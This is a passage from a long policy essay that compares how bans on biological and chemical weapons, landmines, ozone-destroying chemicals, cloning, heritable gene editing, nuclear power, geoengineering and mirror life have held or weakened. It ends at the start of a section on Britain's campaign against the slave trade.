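In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. At least 68 people died, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not prove it. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) later showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

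Western governments learned far more from Pasechnik, who defected in October 1989. Britain and the United States confronted Moscow privately in May 1990, and Mikhail Gorbachev denied having any biological weapons. Foreign experts first visited some of the sites in 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it. Under Vladimir Putin, however, officials have again called it purely defensive.

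The US State Department (2025) believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet biological weapons programme instead of dismantling it, and still has an offensive programme. Its public evidence is mostly Russian secrecy and the renovation of a former weapons laboratory. This gives reason for suspicion, but it is weaker evidence than defectors' testimony about the Soviet period.

In the seventeen years between the signing and Pasechnik's defection, the ban mainly led the Soviet government to hide its programme. Inspections might have achieved more, because by 1986 the mere prospect of foreigners visiting Soviet sites, raised by talks on chemical weapons, had led the Politburo to set deadlines for destroying its biological stockpiles and bomb-filling machines. The military repeatedly won delays, and advanced research, which is easier to conceal, continued.

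Biological work is also hard to inspect because the same equipment and skills can serve medicine or war. The State Department admits it has difficulty distinguishing Iran's permitted research and drug production from work the convention would prohibit. The convention's members negotiated a verification system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and are now discussing verification again. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after the August session, members had five negotiating days left to agree on recommendations for a 2027 review conference.

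The convention has a better record on use. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), part of the American military's National Defense University, finds very limited known use of biological weapons since 1945 and no public reports that any country has a large programme today. But the American government accuses North Korea of running a national programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025).

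No government openly claims a right to have biological weapons. This probably limits what governments can do with them, since an army can't easily train its troops to use a weapon the government denies having. But the absence of open programmes is weak evidence that there are no secret ones. The number of states with active programmes seems to have peaked in 1990, possibly at eight, fifteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force.

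### How poison gas became taboo

Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, so the taboo against it had to overcome an existing practice. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, the political scientist Richard Price traces the taboo's growth from the Hague peace conferences around 1900 to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993. He attributes the taboo to particular historical events and politics, not simply to the cruelty of gas. Governments came to treat the use of gas as uncivilised. This suited powerful states, which could condemn chemical weapons as the "poor man's bomb" while keeping more destructive weapons.

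In an interview for BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price described how the taboo against gas grew stronger. Governments that used gas would not admit it, which reinforced the idea that using it was abnormal. The public got used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs, but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. The longer armies went without using gas, the more people believed that nobody should ever use it.

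Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, argues instead that the norm builds on a much older taboo against poison, which soldiers associated with treachery and invisible killing. Price's account implies that decades of condemnation and restraint can create a taboo around other banned technologies, but Moon's suggests that one may never form around a technology that doesn't already arouse disgust. Both explanations could be true, because the old revulsion could have made the early condemnations more persuasive.

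Neither coercion nor legitimacy has produced complete abstention from chemical weapons. States or other groups have used them in almost every decade since their invention, according to Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons*.

The convention added inspections to the taboo. Its 193 members must declare their stockpiles and weapons factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check the declarations, watch the destruction and visit ordinary chemical plants. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members had declared by then. Russia had destroyed none of its stockpile by April 2001 but finished in 2017. Both countries missed the convention's deadlines by years without serious punishment. Inspections therefore helped mainly by assuring each government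 that the others were destroying their weapons.

### Forced disarmament in Syria

Outside powers forced Syria to join the convention. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026) reports that President Bashar al-Assad, who denied responsibility, agreed to give up his arsenal under pressure from Russia and the United States, while Washington and its allies threatened air strikes. His government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The threat of strikes, which were not carried out, led to the removal of all of these chemicals from the country within a year.

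Assad kept part of the programme, however. AP (2026) reports that his government declared 26 sites, but that the OPCW has reason to believe there were 100 more. His forces used sarin again, and also chlorine, which has so many civilian uses that no inspectorate could remove it from a country. *Beyond Obama's Red Lines* (Kasapoğlu, 2019) cites studies that counted 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and blamed Assad's forces for 98 percent of them. Most of the attacks came after Syria joined the convention.

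Other governments were slow to punish these attacks. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017, and struck other targets with Britain and France in 2018. OPCW members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. They had never suspended any other member's.

Inspectors got full cooperation only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Members restored Syria's voting rights in July, and in August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that 18 suspects, including senior officers, are in custody. But Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that 19 of 26 questions about Syria's original declaration remain open. The new leaders want good relations with the West, so their cooperation may come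 as much from self-interest as from belief in the rule.

The Syrian case fits Hurd's description of obedience based on fear. Assad surrendered his declared chemical weapons when an attack seemed imminent, hid the rest, and resumed gassing people when the danger had passed. But without the threat he might have kept all 1,300 tonnes, and his forces might have killed many more people with them.

### Did the violations weaken the rule?

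Soon after the Ghouta attack, Price (2013) argued that it was strengthening the taboo against chemical weapons. Both sides in the Syrian war denied using gas, much of the world reacted with outrage, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. After several more years of attacks, Price still concluded in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2019) that the norm was not eroding overall. He based this on the kinds of violation, other governments' reactions, whether states' practice matched their beliefs, and how well institutions applied the rule.

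E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists several facts that count against optimism about the taboo. The air strikes threatened in 2013 never happened, the Security Council could not agree on how to assign blame for the Ghouta attack, and most of those responsible seemed unlikely to face trial soon. The book *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* argues that applying the taboo to Syria made the crisis worse.

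If denial and condemnation both count as support for a taboo, almost no violation can count as evidence against it. A harder test is whether other armies start using the weapon. Russia's conduct in Ukraine suggests that one has, at least with a milder chemical. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use the tear gas CS but bans it as a method of warfare. According to the Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*, Russian drones drop CS grenades into trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where drones and artillery can kill them.

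Laboratories working for the OPCW found the tear gas CS in samples from the front in November 2024, and again in two reports in 2025. Ukraine supplied the samples, and the first report did not identify who had used the gas. *Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons confirms Russia's use of chemical weapons* (Shumilin, 2025) notes that the United States had also accused Russia in May 2024 of using chloropicrin, a more dangerous choking agent. Ukraine's own count of attacks with hazardous chemicals rose from over 4,600 in late 2024 to more than 14,000 two years later. stol.it's *Russland setzte Tränengas gegen ukrainische Truppen ein* reports that a Ukrainian investigation linked one tear gas grenade to the Russian military in November 2026, the first time anyone had established such a link.

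Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* reports that thirty-four countries and the European Union then called on Russia to stop and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible. Those countries make up fewer than a fifth of the convention's members. Russia denies the charge and argues that the OPCW has no mandate to investigate. In TASS's *Ukraine's chemical weapon provocations, terrorism*, Russia's envoy accuses Ukraine of developing chemical weapons.

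By Hurd's reasoning, these denials and counter-accusations mean that Russia still professes to accept the rule. But denials are easy to make, and the gas is useful in trench warfare. The evidence from Ukraine suggests that the ban is weakening in the marginal case of a chemical that police forces use every day, but not that armies now regard nerve gas as normal.

### Russia's neighbours leave the landmine treaty

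The Ottawa treaty, which 122 countries signed in December 1997, forbids members to make, keep or use anti-personnel mines, which a person's step can set off, but allows anti-tank mines. Russia and the United States never joined. The treaty relies mainly on members' reports on themselves and on the stigma that campaigners attached to anti-personnel mines, which go on maiming civilians for years after a war.

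Five members near Russia have left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal at the end of December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. Their parliaments approved withdrawal by wide margins. The vote was 157 to 18 in Finland and 66 to 14 in Latvia, and nobody voted against it in Lithuania.

The main reason was fear of Russia. Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, said his country needed to defend itself against an aggressive neighbour that had never accepted the ban. According to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines and will use them*, the government will manufacture mines but lay them only if a Russian attack becomes a realistic threat. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, wants to be able to mine the eastern border within 48 hours.

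Polish supporters of withdrawal also cite the war in Ukraine. In UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention to deploy its own production*, the lawmaker Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska says that almost three million anti-personnel mines significantly delayed the Russian invasion in 2022. The effect of the mines is hard to separate from everything else that slowed the Russians. Ukraine was a member of the treaty at the time, so if she is right, it was breaking the ban on a large scale.

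Ukraine has since declared the treaty "suspended" for the duration of the war. Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the notice period ends, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters evidently foresaw that governments would most want mines during a war, but they gave nobody the power to enforce this rule.

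Defenders of the treaty answer that mines harm civilians whatever the army that lays them intends. Mines and other explosives left over from wars killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. In *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, Overton (2026) warns that the purchase would endanger civilians and weaken the protections that the treaty helped to build. Zalewski answers that mines in a warehouse hurt nobody, which is true until a war starts. Mines laid during a war may stay in the ground long after the fighting ends, and mines and unexploded munitions may now contaminate almost a quarter of Ukraine's territory.

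Fear of Russia does not fully explain which countries left the landmine treaty. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed, arguing that withdrawals would weaken the stigma against landmines everywhere. More than 150 other members also remain, though most of them face no comparable threat.

### Secret cheating and open withdrawal

The treaties on biological weapons and landmines both lack inspectors and rely on stigma. The Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons treaty from the beginning, while five European states kept mines illegal for years and left the landmine treaty only after debating the matter in parliament and giving notice. A ban that rests on legitimacy can therefore fail through secret cheating or open withdrawal, and a lack of coercion alone cannot explain which happens.

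The type of government probably explains part of the difference, since a democracy would have found it hard to hide a programme with dozens of sites from its press and parliament. The purpose of the weapon probably matters too. Mines can deter an invasion only if the enemy knows about them, whereas a government that announced a germ weapons programme would gain little and disgrace itself. A strong stigma may also lead violators to cheat in secret, because leaving the ban openly would harm them more than lying. In that case, a stronger stigma reduces the number of violators but makes those who remain harder to find.

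Open withdrawal harms the other members' security less than secret violation does, because they can see it coming and respond. They had no such warning of the Soviet programme. But open withdrawal by respected governments may do more harm to the norm, since it implies that a decent country may use the weapon when it feels threatened, while secret violators still pretend to accept the ban.

Coercion helped enforce the ban on chemical weapons, but it was not decisive. It got Syria's declared stockpile destroyed, and inspectors noticed the gaps in the declaration years before the new government filled them. It did not stop Assad from using gas, partly because Russia protected him in the Security Council. Nor has it stopped the use of tear gas in Ukraine, where the accused is Russia itself, a nuclear power and permanent member of the Council. Sanctions work best against weak states without powerful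 allies, which are seldom the most dangerous violators.

### Did states give up only weapons they did not need?

A sceptic could say that all three bans succeeded only where armies had little use for the weapon. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) refers to a general view that chemical weapons have "little military utility". Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a senior Soviet strategist whom Zilinskas quotes, considered them secondary weapons that lost their importance once nuclear weapons existed. If so, the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical weapons may be an example of what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suspected of treaties in general, that states agree to do what requires little sacrifice.

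The landmine withdrawals support the sceptic. Poland joined the treaty in 2012 and finished destroying its mines in 2016. A decade later, its deputy defence minister called mines one of the most important parts of its eastern defences. By then the government had revised its estimate of the danger, with no change to the treaty's text.

But chemical weapons can be useful in war. Kasapoğlu argues that they greatly changed the war in Syria, where Assad's army treated them as ordinary battlefield weapons rather than a last resort. Gas works well against rebels or civilians without masks, but much less well against a modern army that has trained for it. Most governments with chemical industries could make such weapons for use against poorly equipped opponents, but few have, and the sceptic's argument does not explain why.

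A weapon's military usefulness is also partly a result of the ban. Armies forbidden to own a weapon do not spend decades improving it or learning to fight with it, so it comes to look less useful than it might have been. Soviet planners, by contrast, spent heavily on biological weapons, which other powers had given up, and historians still do not know against whom, or in what circumstances, they meant to use them.

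## Why have bans on some civilian technologies lasted with little policing?

Companies, doctors and scientists have also given up technologies they could have used, often with little need for government policing. The research group AI Impacts calls such cases "resisted technological temptations". Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them.

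| Technology | Who wanted it | Who accepted the limits | What backed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Makers of refrigerators, foam and spray cans | Every government | Trade limits, payments to poorer states, substitutes |
| Human cloning | Very few people | Nearly all governments and scientists | Criminal law in many countries, danger to the child |
| Heritable gene editing | Some researchers, investors and would-be parents | Most governments and scientific bodies | Criminal law, limits on approval, professional disgrace |
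| Nuclear power in the United States | Electricity companies and often the federal government | Regulators and much of the public | Safety rules that raised costs |
| Solar geoengineering | Some climate researchers and start-ups | Many scientists and campaigners | Protest and refusal of permission |
| Mirror life | A few biologists | Many of the scientists best placed to make it | Their own judgement and that of funders |

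### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans, might destroy ozone in the stratosphere. The ozone layer blocks ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The first restrictions cost little. According to Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, the United States outlawed CFCs in aerosols by 1978, when pump sprays were already a cheap alternative. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in CFC production and consumption by 1998, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban.

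A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol might have grown rich by making CFCs for everyone else, but the trade rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* removed that opportunity. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members from 1990 and stop exporting to them from 1993. Members could exempt a non-member that proved it was following the rules, so a government outside the treaty could escape the trade restrictions by complying. Iran's leaders, by contrast, had reason to doubt that compliance would spare them an attack.

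The economist Scott Barrett considers these trade rules the main reason countries joined and complied. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he writes that members never had to impose the restrictions, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because members would benefit from restricting trade, which would stop CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

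Poorer states also received money and extra time. Since 1990, rich members have paid developing countries' compliance costs through the Multilateral Fund. The Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports about $4.5 billion in grants to 144 countries since 1991, an average of less than $1 million per country per year. When a member falls behind, the others mostly offer help. According to the World Bank, they punish only in extreme cases, in which a country can lose its rights and privileges under the treaty.

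This help for members that fall behind fits Chayes and Chayes's approach, though Downs and colleagues would point to the trade threat behind it. The payments probably also made the threat more acceptable. Barrett warns that using blunt trade sanctions to enforce an agreement that others consider unfair would lack legitimacy and might start a trade war. Poor countries had done little to damage the ozone layer, so a treaty that made them pay for the repair could easily have seemed unfair.

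KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that every state has ratified the Protocol and that the world has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). Progress is uneven from year to year. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes that year's large hole to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and quotes a scientist who thinks it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

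### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

CFC-11 makes foam insulation expand. Legal production was due to end worldwide by 2010, after which emissions should have kept falling as old foam and equipment leaked what remained. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka announced that emissions had risen instead. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* reports that emissions in 2014–16 were more than 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, above the 2002–2012 average.

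To find the source, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which pointed to a source nearby. The researchers then used weather data to simulate how pollution plumes travel and worked out where the gas had come from, as they explain in Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly because of Shandong and Hebei provinces. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The researchers could not trace the rest because many regions have too few monitoring stations.

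Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had obtained evidence from 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces that they were using CFC-11 to make foam. Traders told its investigators most of the industry preferred the banned gas because it was better and cheaper. Some manufacturers told the New York Times they turned to illegal CFC-11 because the legal substitute had become scarce and expensive, according to Dialogue Earth's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*.

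The Chinese government responded by investigating 1,172 businesses in August 2018. Cooling Post reports that officials closed two illegal production sites and seized 29.9 tons of CFC-11. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019. By then emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level.

The evidence that the raids caused the fall is less clear. The Environmental Investigation Agency noted that China had found only three small production sites, while the Protocol's technical experts estimated illegal output at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year (Cooling Post). Measurements of related chemicals also suggest that production was declining in 2017 or 2018, so some of the fall may have come before the August inspections. Producers may have stopped because they expected the government to act once the emissions were public, but nobody has shown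 this directly.

In April 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of an insulation company to 10 months in prison for using the banned gas CFC-11. China Daily reports that the company paid a fine of 700,000 yuan and forfeited over 1.4 million yuan in profits from three years of using the gas. Leaving aside the prison sentence, the fine alone would not have deterred a company with no moral objection to breaking the ban, even if it was certain to be caught, because the fine was only about half the profit. With the profit also seized, a chance of detection of about 67 percent would have been enough.

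The ban on CFC-11 needs little policing partly because the gas escapes into the air, where a few stations can detect it from another country without any government's permission. Even so, scientists took about five years to notice and announce an increase in emissions. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, but detection this slow would not be enough for a ban that a single violation would defeat.

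Legal emissions are now a larger problem for the Montreal Protocol than smuggling. The treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western et al., 2026) finds that these emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery, and Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) puts the delay at about seven years. In November 2025, members agreed to improve regional air monitoring but could not agree on what to do about the exemption (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

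The fund is also shrinking as the treaty's work grows. Since 2016 members have been extending the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs and do not harm ozone but warm the climate. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was $965 million, and the Environmental Investigation Agency had estimated that the new one would need to be at least $1.23 billion.

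### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996, and laws against cloning people quickly followed. The Council of Europe adopted a treaty banning it in 1998, and Britain made it punishable by up to ten years in prison in 2001. The United States has no federal law against it, though several states do. In 2005 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding declaration calling on governments to prohibit human cloning, but 34 countries voted against it. Governments disagreed mainly about cloning embryos for research, and hardly any defended cloning babies.

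No one is known to have cloned a person since. The danger to the child is one reason. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and when Chinese scientists cloned two macaques in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers. Human cloning also offers little benefit, since infertile couples have other ways to have children. Companies openly clone pet dogs and polo ponies, which suggests that firms will sell cloning when it is legal and customers want it.

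Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, has more obvious buyers. It might let parents avoid passing on a disease, and perhaps one day choose other traits. About 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015, the US Congress has repeatedly barred the drug regulator from considering applications to do so, which blocks clinical trials without making the act a crime.

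In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade this but set no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. An amendment to China's criminal code that took effect in March 2021 allows up to seven years in prison for implanting an edited or cloned human embryo.

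A journalist, not an inspector, uncovered the experiment by finding the trial in a public registry. He Jiankui then announced the births himself, apparently expecting praise. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy and had raised no public alarm, although most of their profession condemned the work once it was public. People who believe in a rule may still not report a colleague who breaks it. The ban held afterwards, partly because scientists who want fame and clinics that want patients have to tell people what they are doing. A violator with no need for publicity would be much harder to catch.

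Investors are now testing the ban. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to develop embryo editing. Preventive raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The company said it would start with laboratory research and go further only if the method proved safe. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

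In May 2025, by contrast, three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members make treatments that edit the cells of living patients, so they have commercial as well as ethical reasons to keep their work separate from embryo editing. If embryo editing harmed a child, the scandal could turn the public against both.

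### Nuclear power in the United States

Electricity companies in the United States nearly stopped starting new nuclear plants, even though American governments never banned nuclear power. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 percent of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about 20 percent since the late 1980s. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger's AI Impacts essay making the general case that long bans are possible, attributes the stall to a "regulatory ratchet". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up in the mid-1970s, kept adding safety requirements until new plants were no longer profitable.

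Rules for nuclear plants can work like a ban even if no legislator intends one. Each new requirement may seem reasonable on its own, but some force builders to redo work or wait for approval while they pay interest on billions of dollars. Companies compared the cost of a nuclear plant with that of a coal or gas plant, so the rules could deter them even if they saw nothing wrong with nuclear power, and the government did not have to hunt for secret reactors.

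Heninger sums up the result as no new American nuclear plants between 1978 and 2023, but concedes in a footnote that this is "not quite fair". The period starts when work began on one plant and ends when builders finished another, the third reactor at Vogtle in Georgia, which they had started in 2013. Many other reactors begun before 1978 opened in the 1980s, and one at Watts Bar in Tennessee, begun in 1973, opened in 2016.

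Regulation probably raised costs a great deal, but other factors also discouraged companies from building reactors. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and companies were already cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Later, cheap natural gas made it harder for new reactors to compete. The case would be a clearer example of forgoing a tempting technology if reactors would clearly have been profitable without the regulation.

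Other countries kept building reactors. France came to get most of its electricity from nuclear power, and China has opened dozens of reactors since 2000. Heninger argues that American rules still slowed invention worldwide, since even China's most novel reactors follow old designs. An experimental molten salt reactor there is based on one that ran at Oak Ridge in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969, and another draws on a German reactor that began operating in 1967. If he is right, restraint in one leading country can delay new designs abroad, but it doesn't stop other countries from using existing ones.

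American policy has since changed direction. The restraint on nuclear power had consisted mainly of costs and procedures, and it had few committed defenders once powerful buyers appeared. Reactors are still expensive to build, and the two new ones at Vogtle cost over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate. But technology companies want steady power for data centres, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from a reactor that its owner plans to reopen at Three Mile Island. Congress passed a law that year to speed up licensing. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications within 18 months, and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

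### Restraint before the technology exists

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, most likely with particles that aircraft spread in the stratosphere. The estimated cost is a few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford. Opponents fear that it could disrupt rainfall, give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels, and cause rapid warming if it suddenly stopped.

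Geoengineering is not explicitly illegal, according to Heninger, and scientists have published many computer studies of it. Heninger's claim that opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research is therefore too strong, but opponents have had more success in stopping outdoor experiments. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled a balloon flight for a Harvard project after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region. The flight would only have tested equipment and would not have released any particles. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024.

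This restraint has weakened too. In 2025 a British government agency announced £57 million for research that could include small outdoor experiments, and Stardust, an Israeli-American start-up, raised $60 million to develop particles and ways to spread them. But Tennessee and Florida have outlawed geoengineering. Particles in the stratosphere can also affect ozone. The Montreal Protocol's scientists cover this effect in their next assessment, due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

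Mirror life is further from being made. Many of life's molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that one might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might have few natural predators. They thought making one was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

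Some of these scientists had been working towards mirror cells, including the biologist Kate Adamala, who gave up her project. Their warning was more persuasive because they had more to lose from a ban than most people. In 2025 an advisory committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

Researchers disagree more about where the ban should begin. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and some chemists worry that a broad ban would block harmless work. A narrow ban on complete mirror organisms would block almost no work today, but it would let scientists develop most of the necessary parts, making the last step easier for someone who rejected the ban. A ban that started earlier, such as at the mirror version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, would leave more steps between permitted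 research and a mirror organism, but it would also restrict more legitimate research.

### Did these bans last only because demand was weak?

Sceptics say that weapons bans succeed when armies do not need the weapon. They can make a similar objection to these civilian bans, since few people want a cloned child, nobody yet knows how to make a mirror bacterium, and refrigerator makers did not care which gas they used as long as it worked. If they are right, we can learn little from these bans about technologies that many actors badly want.

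For CFCs, the objection often rests on the claim that companies already had substitutes in 1987. Dugoua tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 molecules experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared these with mentions of other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. There was little work on the substitutes before the Protocol and a great deal afterwards. Her main estimate is that the treaty increased patents by about 400 percent and articles by about 500 percent. A second method, which weights the comparison chemicals to match the substitutes' earlier record more closely, gives increases of 135 and 180 percent.

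Patents climbed gradually after the treaty was signed. If companies had invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret until the treaty made them valuable, patents would have jumped immediately. Consumer pressure is also an unlikely explanation, since patents rose about as much for molecules that did not go into consumer products.

The findings weaken the objection but don't refute it. Chemists had known most of these molecules on paper for decades, and the remaining work was to test their safety and adapt them to each use. Companies could also make large early cuts by recycling CFCs and wasting less. Dugoua interprets the 1987 target as what the industry thought it could achieve with enough research. Each round of research then made the next, stricter target cheaper to accept. A ban can therefore help create the substitutes that sustain it, but negotiators have to start with a target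 that companies think they can meet.

The illegal use of CFC-11 supports the sceptics. Some manufacturers went back to the banned gas when the substitute became expensive, even though the treaty, the fund and the law were all in place. They had apparently complied more because of price than because they believed in the rule.

Barrett admires the Protocol but thinks conditions were unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing the chemicals cost little relative to the benefit of preventing deaths from skin cancer, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the substitutes. Few of these conditions held for climate change. In 1988 a conference in Toronto recommended cutting the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005, but by 2004 they had risen by 32 percent. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, Canada promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions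 to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were about 30 percent above that target.

Weak enforcement could explain Kyoto's failure just as well as strong demand for fossil fuels. A country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 percent, but it could escape this penalty by insisting on a generous new limit before agreeing to take part. The two explanations are hard to separate, because governments that expect a ban to be expensive have a reason to keep its penalties weak. Barrett adds that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe, so it is difficult to fix weak enforcement just by writing harsher penalties into a treaty.

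Some of AI Impacts' examples involve large potential benefits. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. During the Covid pandemic, faster testing might have saved many lives, and thousands of people offered to take part. But Heninger notes that regulation had reduced such trials almost to nothing, and Britain ran its first small Covid challenge trial only in 2021, after regulators had already approved vaccines. The restrictions held despite an urgent public need, but vaccine companies could still use ordinary trials, and the people who might have benefited could not run a trial themselves. A large benefit to society therefore does not always give anyone a strong incentive to break a rule.

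AI Impacts finds its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching for promising examples of technologies that someone resisted. This is a reasonable way to learn whether restraint is possible, but even a long list of successes would not show how often such bans work. To estimate that, researchers would also need the cases in which people tried to stop a technology and failed, and some measure of how much each technology was worth to those who wanted it.

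None of these bans has lasted for decades against many actors who each expected a large private gain, had no good substitute and could hide what they were doing. The ban on heritable gene editing may come closest to facing those conditions. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already avoid it by screening embryos, so demand for editing is limited today. If editing became safe and could give children advantages that screening cannot, clinics in permissive countries could offer it to parents from anywhere, and those parents would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

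## When can state coercion replace voluntary compliance?

The civilian bans that lasted with little policing mostly covered things with weak demand or good substitutes. When many people badly want to break a rule, a government may have to force them to obey it for decades. In *Global prohibition regimes*, Nadelmann (1990) asked why this works for some activities and not others. He compared worldwide bans on piracy, slavery, counterfeiting, drug trafficking, aircraft hijacking and other activities, and found that most of the bans went through four or five stages.

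At first most societies accept the activity, and governments often take part in it. Legal scholars, religious groups and other campaigners then persuade people that it is evil. Next they press all states to outlaw it and sign treaties against it. If they succeed, police in much of the world start enforcing the ban. Sometimes the activity then shrinks until it survives only on a small scale and in obscure places. This happened to the Atlantic slave trade but has not happened to drug trafficking.

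Nadelmann thought that the success of enforcement depends mainly on the activity being banned, however committed the ban's supporters are. Police have the most trouble with activities that require few resources and no special skill, are easy to hide, are unlikely to be reported, and are in strong demand with poor substitutes. Selling drugs has all these features, while hijacking an airliner has almost none, since passengers raise the alarm and airports can search everyone who boards.

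Nadelmann added that technology can change both the activity and the means of policing it, so a ban may become harder to enforce without losing support. He also counted a ban as successful even if some violations continued, so his theory is more useful for explaining the end of the slave trade than for judging a ban on a pathogen that a single laboratory could release.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

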